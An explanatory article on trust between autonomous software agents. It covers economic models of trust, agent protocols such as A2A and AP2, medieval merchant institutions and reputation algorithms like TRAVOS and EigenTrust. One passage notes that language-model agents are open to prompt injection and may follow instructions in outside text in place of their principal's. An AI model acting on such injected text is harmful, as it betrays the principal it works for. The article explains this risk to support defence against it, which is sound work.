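# Trust, reputation and verifiable assurance between autonomous agents

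## What it means for one agent to rely on another

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose goals it serves and whose money it spends. In 2025 technology companies and blockchain developers proposed common standards for dealings between agents of different principals. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and message one another, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, lets them buy things. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares these standards by the grounds they give an agent for relying on another it does not know.

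People had to decide whether to rely on one another long before software agents did, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have each defined "trust" to suit their own problems. The differences matter in practice because a mechanism can provide trust in one sense but not in the others.

### Trust, reliance and assurance

Computer scientists adopted a definition of trust that the sociologist Diego Gambetta gave in 1988. Under this definition, quoted in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000), calling someone trustworthy means that they will probably do something useful to us, or at least harmless, and that this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating. The definition combines an estimate of probability with a threshold for acting on it. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) separates the two, calling the estimate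 "reliability trust" and the willingness to act on it "decision trust". In Jøsang's example, an old, frayed rope hangs from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would do so in a real fire, even though their opinion of the rope is the same.

The economist Oliver Williamson objected that if trust is only a probability, the word adds nothing to the ordinary vocabulary of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that it would add nothing in that case, but they reply that a single number doesn't show the reasons behind it. A buyer may put a seller's chance of delivering at 70% because the seller is clumsy, or because it sometimes pockets the money, and the precautions that help in one case are useless in the other.

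Philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. To rely on something is to plan on its happening. A person who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed if it breaks, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows Annette Baier in holding that only trust can be betrayed. Trust is an attitude of the party who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. One is often present without the other, as when a buyer trusts a cheat or turns away an honest seller.

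People disagree about whether a program can betray anyone, but most of the mechanisms that agents use do not depend on the answer. For those mechanisms, it is enough to define trust as accepting a possible loss because one expects another party to behave well. *Trust Versus Rationality* quotes a similar definition from Rousseau and colleagues, "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations".

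Assurance makes such acceptance less necessary. Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, define it as the perception that a partner's incentives will lead it to cooperate. They reserve "trust" for a tendency to view a partner favourably when one knows too little about it. They theorise that lasting, committed relationships provide assurance but cause people to miss opportunities elsewhere, and that trust helps people to leave these relationships. In their survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans, the Americans were more trusting of people in general, while the Japanese considered it more useful to deal through personal relations. These results fit the theory, but a survey of attitudes cannot establish what produced them.

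For software, the definition of assurance needs to be broader, because technical barriers can serve the same purpose as incentives. Assurance will therefore mean any grounds for expecting good behaviour that lie in incentives or technical constraints, whatever the other party's character. It is not always easy to distinguish from trust. The political scientist Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people take our interests into account because they want to keep the relationship going, which is assurance under this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that his account seems to describe only reliability. It also notes that, past some point, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them, but whether assurance actually weakens trust is a question for experiment.

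### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) reports an experiment on what people do without any assurance. Subjects played once, anonymously, with no contracts, no punishment and no reputation to protect. A page of the same title in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics describes the design and results. There were 32 pairs, and each person had $10. The first person in each pair could send any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. The second then chose how much to return. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player who foresaw this would send nothing.

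Thirty of the 32 first movers sent money, and five sent everything. The average across the group was $5.16. Of the 28 second movers who were sent more than $1, twelve gave back a dollar or nothing, and about as many gave back more than their partner had sent. First movers lost 50 cents on average. When the experimenters showed a new group a summary of these results, first movers gained $1.10 on average, mostly because second movers returned more. The difference in paybacks between the two groups was significant only at the 10% level.

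It is uncertain how much of this was trust, because a first mover may send money out of plain generosity, as *Reciprocal Motives* points out. The pattern itself has held up. FORRT's *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one repeat of the study, from 2000, and counts it a success. The economist Colin Camerer, quoted in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006), found across many such experiments that the return to trust is "around zero". People may accept that return on their own $10, but it is a poor one for an agent that spends its principal's money thousands of times a day.

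### The prepaid job

Mechanisms can be compared numerically using a simpler variant of the trust game, in which a buyer pays 100 in advance for work that costs the seller 60 and is worth 140 to the buyer.

| What happens | Seller's net | Buyer's net |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 40 | 40 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the money and does nothing | 100 | −100 |

The seller gains 60 by cheating, but this destroys the 80 of joint profit that doing the job honestly would have produced. If both parties expect the seller to cheat, the buyer never pays and that profit is also lost.

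The buyer faces two separate problems. Before paying, it does not know whether the seller is competent or well disposed. Economists call this problem of hidden quality adverse selection. After paying, it cannot control what the seller does, and even a competent seller may earn the most by doing nothing. This is the problem of hidden action, or moral hazard. A test of skill helps with hidden quality but does not reduce the seller's temptation to keep the 100 without delivering. A penalty for non-delivery reduces that temptation and may deter incompetent sellers, but it cannot make them competent.

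Take hidden quality first, in a single deal. Let *p* be the chance that the seller is honest and delivers. The buyer gains 40 with probability *p* and loses 100 with probability 1 − *p*, so on average paying is worthwhile when

40*p* ≥ 100(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≥ 100/140, or about 71%.

A seller that delivers two times in three is not reliable enough. In the trust game, fewer than half of the second movers left their partner better off.

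Hidden action looks different once the parties can meet again. Suppose the buyer offers the same job every round and never again hires a seller that has cheated it. Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 giving how much the next round's payoff counts against this round's. An honest seller earns 40 + 40*d* + 40*d*² and so on without end, a sum that comes to 40/(1 − *d*). A cheat earns 100 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays when

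40/(1 − *d*) ≥ 100, that is, when *d* ≥ 0.6.

The discount factor covers both impatience and the risk that no further job will come. For a perfectly patient seller, a factor of 0.6 means a 60% chance of another job after each one. That gives an expected 2.5 jobs, which at 40 each are worth the 100 the seller could have taken at once.

Castelfranchi and Falcone discuss a game-theoretic account on which trust arises only where one party's trust gives the other a selfish reason to let it down. The single prepaid job fits this account. They call the account too narrow because being trusted can also give a party a reason to perform, as it does in the repeated job with *d* above 0.6, where a seller of the same character has different prospects.

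The second threshold holds only if the buyer notices that it was cheated and recognises the seller when they next meet. The seller must also never know that a job is the last, since *d* is zero on that job.

### What changes when the parties are software

Recognition is the first condition to fail, because an agent that cheats can often open a new account, whereas a human tradesman who cheats a town has to move away to escape his reputation. If new names are free and buyers will hire newcomers, a cheat earns 100 in every round and an honest seller earns 40, so cheating is more profitable at any discount factor. This is why researchers are interested in how much a new identity should cost.

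Copying can also make cheating more profitable. Suppose a seller that normally takes one job per round runs ten copies of itself and accepts ten prepaid jobs at once, before any buyer can warn the others. Cheating on all ten gains 600, while the future business at stake is still one job per round, worth 40*d*/(1 − *d*). This raises the threshold for *d* from 0.6 to about 0.94. Copying can help buyers too, because one copy's record is evidence about the others as long as they all run the same code under the same instructions.

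A seller's record may soon stop describing the seller, because its principal can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight. Hu and Rong advise buyers to put a seller on probation again after a major update, and to reassess it after a change of owner or of model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A seller can also go astray in the middle of a job without any change to its code. Agents built on language models are open to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in outside text instead of its principal's. A seller with a good record and every incentive to deliver may therefore still fail because a third party has taken over its behaviour.

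Software is in one respect easier to deal with than a human seller, because a buyer can in principle inspect it. Nobody can read a person's intentions, but a buyer can read code if the seller discloses it, and must then verify that the disclosed code is the code that runs. Inspection helps less with a language model, because no one can yet reliably tell from its billions of weights what it will do.

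The law backs most human trade with strangers, but its support is less certain when agents trade. A software agent is not ordinarily a legal person, so an injured buyer must make a claim against someone behind it, and it may be unclear whether that is the principal, the operator or the developer. Hu and Rong recommend tying agents to legal entities, or to pseudonyms that still allow redress, when the stakes are high.

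### Hashes, signatures and blockchains

Much of the technical assurance available to agents relies on three tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, changing even a comma produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second input that matches. If buyer and seller each keep the fingerprint of the job description, neither can later pass off an altered version as the original. The fingerprint does not show who wrote the description.

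A digital signature fills that gap. The signer has a secret key and a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key and the message (in practice, usually the message's hash) to compute a value that no one without the secret key could produce, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the message is changed afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature establishes that someone with the secret key signed this exact message, but not that the message is true or that the key is still under its owner's control.

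A blockchain is a shared record copied across many computers. New entries go into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the link to all the later blocks. A shared rule determines who may add the next block, usually by requiring participants to spend computing power or deposit money. No single operator can then quietly rewrite the record, although an attacker who controls enough of the computing power or deposits might. Like a signature, an entry doesn't prove that its contents are true, so an entry stating that the seller delivered shows only that someone entered it.

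### Six bases of trust in agent protocols

Hu and Rong sort the grounds for reliance that they find in agent protocols into six kinds.

| Basis | What the buyer goes by | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, typically from an outside issuer | The issuer may be careless or corrupt; the credential can outlast the good behaviour |
| Claim | The seller's own description of its identity and skills | Nobody has checked it |
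| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what the seller did or ran | Expensive; harmful instructions, correctly executed, also pass |
| Stake | Collateral that the seller forfeits for misconduct | Someone must establish the fault; useless if cheating pays more than the collateral |
| Reputation | Ratings and history from earlier partners | False reports, discarded names, betrayal once the stakes are high |
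| Constraint | Limits on what the seller's agent can reach or do | Limits can leak, and they make the agent less useful |

If a seller offers only a claim, the buyer has to rely entirely on trust. Stake and constraint are purely forms of assurance, and Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust. A brief mainly addresses hidden quality, while a proof mainly addresses hidden action. Reputation addresses both, because a seller's record is evidence of its quality and the fear of losing a good reputation restrains its actions.

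The protocols draw on these bases very unevenly. A2A depends mostly on the claims each agent publishes in its own profile and on the access controls of the organisations using it. This is workable among companies that already know one another but weak among strangers. AP2 attaches a signed mandate to each purchase, recording what the user authorised. The mandate shows whether the agent had permission, but not whether it reasoned well. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries for identity, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. The checkers may have to post collateral.

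Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would require proof and stake for high-impact actions, and use reputation to rank candidates but never to waive a safeguard. They analysed the designs but did not test them with trading agents. The ERC-8004 specification comes closest to their recommendation, but its checks are optional, so they protect only buyers who insist on them.

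## Historical institutions for trade among strangers

In the repeated prepaid job, a seller stays honest because a buyer it cheats will not hire it again. Medieval merchants trading over long distances often lacked this safeguard, since a trader might deal with a given partner only once. Some of them relied on collective enforcement, in which people whom the cheat did not harm also punish him, usually by refusing to deal with him. This differs from private revenge, in which only the victim or his family acts. It also differs from enforcement by a court, which can use force to seize a debtor's goods or jail him, whereas a boycott only takes away his future business.

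The arithmetic of the prepaid job carries over. If a seller meets a new buyer every round, and every buyer turns away sellers who have cheated anyone, honesty still pays when *d* ≥ 0.6, with *d* now counting the next job from any member of the group. But the buyers have to know who cheated. Suppose each later buyer has heard the news with probability *q*. A habitual cheat takes 100 in the first round and 100(1 − *q*) on average in each round after that, so honesty pays only when

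40/(1 − *d*) ≥ 100 + 100(1 − *q*)*d*/(1 − *d*), that is, when *qd* ≥ 0.6.

With *d* at 0.9, two buyers in three must have heard about the cheating. Buyers who weren't harmed also need a reason to turn away a seller who could be useful to them. The group needs a boundary too, because a cheat loses less from expulsion if he can make a living outside. If he can earn 20 a round elsewhere, the threshold for *d* rises from 0.6 to 0.75, even when everyone hears the news.

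### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants with roots in the Maghreb, the Muslim lands west of Egypt, traded across the Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Hundreds of these traders' letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat kept a storeroom, the Geniza, for discarded writings that might contain the name of God.

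Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued from the letters that the Maghribis formed a "coalition". Members hired only one another as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated another member. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, agents could cheat him without harming their own reputations. A trader who cheated therefore risked his capital as well as the fees he earned as an agent. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, reports that 71% of the Maghribi traders worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% of traders in twelfth-century Genoa.

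Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used a model to explain why a merchant in Sicily would give up a good agent who had cheated another merchant. The model assumes that all agents are equally prone to cheat and that nobody punishes a merchant for hiring a cheat. A known cheat expects few future offers and so has little to lose by cheating again, which means a merchant must pay him more to keep him honest.

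The prepaid job illustrates this. At a price *P*, the seller earns *P* − 60 each round by delivering, or *P* once by cheating, so delivering earns at least as much as cheating when *P* ≥ 60/*d*. A seller with a clean record and a *d* of 0.6 will deliver for 100. If a bad record has cut the seller's *d* to 0.5, the buyer must pay 120 to ensure delivery. If *d* is below about 0.43, the necessary price is more than the 140 that the work is worth, so buyers avoid the cheat purely out of self-interest.

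This reasoning depends on what merchants expect of each other. A cheat is expensive to hire only because other merchants will probably avoid him. If merchants expected only the victim's friends to avoid him, his prospects would hardly suffer and he would cost no more to hire than anyone else. Greif argues that the Maghribis expected the whole group to avoid a cheat, while the Genoese did not and so used courts more.

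### A judge without police

Letters can carry news among a few hundred well-connected merchants. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a much larger trading community could manage. They had in mind the fairs of Champagne, a centre of European commerce in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and the "law merchant", the commercial code that medieval traders are said to have developed for themselves.

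Their model starts from the worst case, where no two traders meet twice and none knows a partner's past, so everyone cheats. They add a judge who hears disputes and keeps a list of unpaid judgments but cannot force anyone to pay. The table applies their steps to the prepaid job, assuming that a query costs each party 5, a complaint costs 20 and the judge awards 60.

| Step | What happens | Why it is worth the cost |
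|---|---|---|
| Query | Each party asks the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment | It costs 5 and opens the way to a trade worth 40 |
| Trade | If both records are clean, both deal honestly; otherwise there is no deal | Cheating would gain 60, which the judgment would take back |
| Complaint | A cheated party pays for a hearing | It costs 20 and brings in 60 |
| Judgment | The judge awards damages if the complaint is true | Honest judging keeps the query fees coming |
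| Payment | The cheat pays, or refuses and walks away | Paying preserves future trade worth 35 a round |
| Record | The judge lists any unpaid judgment | Later partners will query and refuse to deal |

A cheat will pay the 60 if the future trade is worth at least as much, which means 35*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 60, or *d* ≥ 0.63. So with these fees, the judge can keep strangers honest at almost the same threshold that applies to a buyer and seller who meet every round. The award has to be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make complaining worthwhile. But if it is too large, the cheat will leave the market instead of paying. For example, a full refund of 100 would require a *d* of at least 0.74.

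A buyer who checks a trader's record helps protect other buyers, because a bad record hurts a trader only if buyers check it. But each buyer would rather leave the expense of checking to others. The judge therefore hears complaints only from parties who queried the other party's record beforehand, which leaves anyone who skips the check more exposed to cheating.

When the system works, nobody cheats, so traders spend money only on queries, never on complaints or damages. In one of the paper's examples, honest trade is stable if *d* is at least 0.9, even though cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half the value of any payment is lost in the transfer.

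A judge could also threaten to invent an unpaid judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader may do best to refuse, because paying once would invite further demands. If the trader refuses, the judge gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues do not solve the case they consider hardest, in which a trader with a real unpaid judgment bribes the judge to hide it. Both profit at the expense of a future partner who knows nothing about the bribe.

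### Guilds and communities

Merchants abroad also had to fear rulers, who could confiscate their goods or fail to protect them from robbers. A ruler loses little if one wronged merchant stays away. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that guilds let merchants make a stronger threat, an embargo by all of them together. Such an embargo is hard to maintain because a merchant who breaks it has waiting customers and few competitors. A guild therefore needed power over its own members, such as the power to bar embargo-breakers from trade at home.

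Greif has also described a community responsibility system, in which a lender needed to know only which town a borrower came from. If the borrower defaulted and his town did not make him pay, a court in the lender's town could seize the goods of any of his fellow townsmen, without having to reach the borrower himself. His townsmen therefore had good reason to press him to pay, and they knew far better than the lender who he was and where to find him.

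### The New York diamond dealers

Diamond dealers often sell on credit, with payment due in 30 or 60 days, and traditionally agree to the sale with a handshake. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied how they enforce such deals at the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Applicants needed two years' experience in the trade. The club displayed each applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object, and it kept new members on probation for two years. Outside dealers could trade in its hall only if a member introduced them and guaranteed their debts.

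Members agree to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. They brought about 150 a year, of which 30 to 40 went to judgment. If the loser pays promptly, the club keeps the case secret. If he has not paid within ten working days, the club posts the decision with his photograph and notifies the other diamond exchanges in a world federation of twenty. As in the model of the law merchant, a dealer who has done wrong can still save his reputation by paying, since only an unpaid judgment damages it. The state still plays some part, because the winner can ask a New York court to confirm an award. Bernstein found that winners rarely need to, partly because the court case would make the default public.

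The club's power to ruin a dealer has limits. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for disparaging the trade to the press, but according to Bernstein because he published a price list that the club opposed. Rapaport challenged the expulsion in court, and the club settled and readmitted him. He later became one of its arbitrators, and his list became widely used in the trade. He had not broken any contracts, so dealers had no business reason to avoid him. Expulsion also leaves a dealer with nothing to lose, so he may sue, which is one reason the arbitrators prefer suspension.

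### The dispute over the evidence

Economists have often cited the Maghribi traders and the Champagne fairs to show that complex trade can do without the state. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), Edwards and Ogilvie reject that reading of the Maghribis. They point out that Maghribi partnerships were formal legal arrangements, that the traders used Jewish courts and could turn to Muslim ones, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make debtors pay. In the article published under the same title in 2012, they accept that a web of trusted associates helped to enforce contracts, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

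Greif answers that he never denied the Maghribis used courts, which could register agreements, settle debts and make misconduct public. He disputes that courts kept overseas agents honest. By his count, the sources his critics cite contain only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. On membership, he finds between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents. In Genoa, by contrast, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. He also reports that about 15% of the Maghribi letters' content concerns other traders' behaviour, as one would expect if that news affected whom they hired.

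Edwards and Ogilvie disagree with Greif even about how to read individual letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement, complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. Edwards and Ogilvie think he faced a formal accusation in court, and that the damage to his reputation only supplemented it. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" means any place where people gather. In another case, from about 1040, a merchant in Fustat appealed to a court several times against his agent in Tunisia, without success, and then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west". The agent complained that people who owed him money were withholding it. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute this hostility to a separate debt, while Greif argues that it was part of the same dispute. On Greif's reading, the merchant still thought the court worth using, but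 the harm to the agent came from other traders.

The two positions are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Goldberg (2012), a historian who reconstructed how these merchants did business, describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms. Greif's counts are good evidence that the traders mostly hired agents from their own group, but they don't by themselves establish that fear of a boycott kept those agents honest. A count of surviving lawsuits also can't show how many agents behaved well because they feared being sued.

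Edwards and Ogilvie have a stronger case on the fairs. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* they find that public institutions enforced the contracts. According to a 2015 Naked Capitalism article summarising the historical evidence, the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Milgrom and colleagues had allowed that a judge might be a local official, and had noted that the fairs controlled entry and jailed cheats. The history undermines the claim that merchants managed without public authority, but it does not refute the logic of the model, because even a public court might have needed the threat of exclusion against a merchant who had already gone home.

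### When members can leave or news stops travelling

A Maghribi trader who cheated could not easily come back unrecognised, because his name, birthplace and relatives identified him. The judge's list works better than gossip in a large community, since a trader can consult one record instead of tracing all of a partner's previous partners, but it identifies traders only by name. A seller who can change names has no reason to pay a judgment of any size. Buyers who realise this will not spend 20 on a complaint or 5 on a query, and honest trade collapses. A cheat could also keep his name and move to another fair. Milgrom and colleagues consider their model weak in this respect, because it does not explain how news of dishonesty travelled between trading centres.

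A ruler cannot escape an embargo by leaving, but merchants can undermine it by trading with him secretly, and the more merchants there are, the harder it is to catch those who do. Community responsibility works among large numbers of strangers because a lender needs to know only a borrower's town. It breaks down if borrowers can lie about where they come from, or if towns grow so large that neighbours no longer know one another.

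The diamond trade has outgrown its original community, and Bernstein described its federation considering a shared computer database of arbitration judgments, which would have served some of the same purposes as ratings in online marketplaces. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that merchants have nonetheless come to trust each other and arbitration less in recent years. His *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes De Beers, the dominant diamond supplier, selling directly to consumers, and low-wage workers in India displacing Western merchants. A database cannot fix this loss of business, and dealers who expect less future business have less to lose from a boycott, even when every other dealer knows they cheated.

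## Reputation as a prediction: computing trust from past conduct

A software agent needs a rule for judging what another agent's past conduct means for their next deal, whereas a diamond dealer who saw a defaulter's photograph on the club's wall could judge for himself. The usual rule turns records of past conduct into a trust value, a number that estimates how the other agent will behave next. Kutvonen, Ruohomaa and Koutrouli, who compared eleven reputation systems, describe the output of such systems as predictions of future behaviour. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) likewise treat a score mainly as an aid to deciding whom to deal with, and treat the incentive it gives sellers to behave well as a side effect.

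Records of a seller's past conduct come from the buyer's direct experience and from the seller's reputation. *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) uses "reputation" to mean the collective opinion of others. A buyer can believe its own experience but usually has little of it. Other agents can supply far more, but they may lie or may have dealt with the seller under different conditions.

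### Marsh's formula

Marsh's *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994) was an early attempt to give artificial agents a formula for trust. Its trust values range from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, and an agent that trusts blindly no longer considers the other party. Complete distrust requires a judgement about a known agent, so it differs from a value of 0, which may mean only that the two agents have never met.

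Marsh distinguished an agent's basic trust, its general disposition formed by all its experience, from its general trust in a particular agent and its situational trust in that agent for a particular task. In his example, a man trusts his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. The formula for situational trust is

utility × importance × general trust,

and the agent cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold of

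perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance.

Suppose a buyer puts utility at 0.8, importance at 0.5 and general trust at 0.6, which gives a situational trust of 0.24. With a risk of 0.3 and a competence of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.14, so the buyer goes ahead. If the risk doubles, the threshold rises to 0.27 and the buyer refuses.

Importance multiplies both sides of this comparison, so it has no effect on the decision unless it is zero. Marsh lists other oddities himself, including that negative utility times negative trust gives positive trust, and that the threshold involves division by zero when competence and distrust exactly cancel. He offered the formula for others to correct. A harder problem is that a buyer has nothing to check 0.24 against, whereas it could check a 75% chance of delivery by giving that estimate to many sellers and seeing whether about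 three-quarters of them deliver.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, compute such a probability from two counts. Their method is simple enough that designers still use it, including recently for negotiating agents built on language models.

Assume that a seller delivers at some fixed but unknown rate *p*, and that before any dealings every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the seller then delivers *r* times and fails *s* times, the probability of that record under a given *p* is proportional to *p*^*r*(1 − *p*)^*s*. By Bayes' rule, this expression also gives the relative likelihood of each rate in the light of the record. The resulting curve is called a beta distribution. Averaging *p* over it means dividing the integral of *p*^(*r*+1)(1 − *p*)^*s* by the integral of *p*^*r*(1 − *p*)^*s*, and the factorials in the two integrals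 cancel to leave

estimate = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. Seven successes and one failure give 0.8, slightly below the observed success rate of 0.875.

The buyer in the prepaid job needs a probability of at least 5/7, or about 71%. The table applies the formula to several records. Its last column gives the chance that the seller's true rate lies within 0.1 of the estimate, which is how Teacy and colleagues measure confidence.

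| Delivered | Failed | Estimate | Buyer's expected gain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −30 | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 5 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.714 | 0 | 43% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 5 | 58% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 11 | 99% |

Three of these sellers delivered 80% of the time, but the buyer would only break even with the one that has done five jobs, because five jobs are weak evidence. The buyer should pay when *r* is at least 2.5*s* + 1.5, so each failure takes 2.5 deliveries to offset. For a single job, only the estimate matters, and the seller with two deliveries and no failures is as good a choice as the one with eight deliveries and two failures. Confidence in the estimate matters when the buyer can look for more evidence before paying.

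The formula also accepts fractions, so a buyer who is half satisfied can report 0.5 of a success and 0.5 of a failure. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving larger transactions more weight so that a seller's many small sales do not outweigh its few large ones.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that a seller delivers at a fixed rate. Suppose a seller delivers 100 times in a row, then stops delivering after a change in its software. Buyers who follow the formula will keep hiring it until it has failed 40 times. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the buyer multiplies both old counts before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, buyers stop hiring the seller after three failures.

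A forgetting factor of 0.9 limits a seller's record to ten outcomes' worth of evidence, so even a flawless seller's estimate cannot rise above 0.92. The estimate for a seller that delivers 80% of the time hovers around 0.75, and one failure can drop it to 0.68, at which point buyers turn away a seller worth hiring. With a factor below one-third, no seller's estimate can reach 0.71.

### Weighing other agents' reports

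A buyer can add other agents' counts to its own if every reporter is honest, the seller treats everyone alike, and the reports are independent, so that no evidence is counted twice. Agents may break the last condition unintentionally. In *SoK*, a survey of agent economies, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that agents sharing models, prompts or tools make dependent errors. Suppose ten agents use the same model to judge a seller's work, and each reports eight successes and two failures. The buyer will count 80 successes and 20 failures and calculate a confidence of 99%, though it may have learned little more than it would have from one agent's report.

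Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reporter's own reputation. Suppose a reporter with a record of eight successes and two failures reports the same record for a seller. Under their formula, the report counts as two successes and half a failure. The resulting estimate is 0.67, which is too low for the prepaid job. A report from an agent with no record has no weight. The method assumes that good traders are reliable reporters, but they may not be, especially when reporting on a competitor.

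Other designers drew on more kinds of evidence. ReGreT, which Sabater and Sierra introduced in 2001, combines a buyer's experience with what others say about the seller and with the standing of the seller's group. It also builds a general reputation from narrower ones, such as reputations for price, quality and punctuality. FIRE, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt introduced in 2004, uses direct experience, witnesses' reports, rules about roles (a buyer might trust any agent of its own company) and references that the seller has collected from past customers. References help when a buyer knows no witnesses, but a seller will naturally show its best ones. Both models take weighted averages of their sources. Teacy and colleagues regard ReGreT and an early model by FIRE's designers as somewhat ad hoc, because their formulas are hand-crafted rather than derived from probability theory.

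The TRAVOS model starts from the beta formula and uses only the buyer's direct experience if that gives enough confidence. Otherwise the buyer asks other agents and judges each one by how well its earlier reports matched what then happened.

Suppose a reporter claims eight successes and two failures, which gives an estimate of 0.75. The buyer divides the scale from 0 to 1 into, for example, five equal bands, and 0.75 falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. The buyer then looks up the earlier times this reporter's estimate fell in that band and the buyer went on to deal with the seller. If the sellers delivered in seven of ten such cases, the beta distribution for seven successes and three failures has 54% of its area between 0.6 and 0.8, so the buyer puts the reporter's accuracy at 0.54. With no earlier cases, the figure would be 0.2, the band's share of the scale.

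The buyer next moves the report towards the flat distribution, in which all rates are equally likely. Because the report's accuracy is 0.54, the buyer keeps 54% of the distance between the report's average and the flat distribution's average of 0.5. It does the same with the standard deviation, which measures the spread. Converted back into counts, the adjusted report is equivalent to about 2.1 successes and 0.8 failures, which the buyer adds to any other evidence it has.

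Adjusting the spread protects the buyer from reporters who exaggerate how much they have seen. If the same reporter claimed 800 successes and 200 failures, simply adding up the reports would let it outweigh all the others. TRAVOS would count only about 6 successes and 2.6 failures. A reporter who is consistently wrong gets an accuracy near zero and has no influence, even if most other reporters are lying too.

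A buyer can learn whether a reporter is reliable only by dealing with the sellers it reports on. If a false bad report leads the buyer to avoid a seller, the buyer never finds out that the report was false.

In *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh later complained that efforts to cope with every attack and circumstance had made trust models too complex for anyone without advanced mathematics to follow. A principal who cannot follow the model cannot easily tell when their agent is relying on a bad estimate.

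### EigenTrust

TRAVOS gives each buyer its own estimate of a seller's trustworthiness. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust in 2003 to assign each member of a file-sharing network a single trust value that all the other members could use. These members, called peers, download files directly from one another, and some of the files are fake.

Each peer scores the others by subtracting bad downloads from good ones and treating any negative result as zero. It then divides its scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. These shares form the rows of a table *C*. The system repeatedly updates a list *t* of everyone's trust values by the rule

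*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*′*t* + *ap*,

where *C*′ is the table with rows and columns swapped, *p* is a fixed distribution over peers trusted in advance, and *a* is the weight on *p*. In words, a peer receives trust from the peers it has served well, and the more they are trusted themselves, the more their opinion counts.

Suppose peer A gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C, B splits its trust equally between A and C, and C gives all of its trust to B. A is the only pre-trusted peer, and *a* is 0.2.

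| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Eventually | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

In round 2, for example, B receives 0.8 × (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.28. The values swing at first and then settle, and any starting point leads to the same final values.

The pre-trusted peers, who might be the network's founders, keep groups from inflating their own standing. Suppose that A is the only pre-trusted peer, that B and C praise only each other, and that A has had no good downloads from either. A peer without good experiences falls back on *p*, so A's trust stays with A. If each peer starts with a third of the trust, the *ap* term removes a fifth of B and C's combined share every round until almost nothing is left. Without that term, they would keep their two-thirds forever. The protection fails if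 a pre-trusted peer is dishonest or is fooled into trusting B. Theorists have also proved limits on how far any such scheme can resist one party posing as many.

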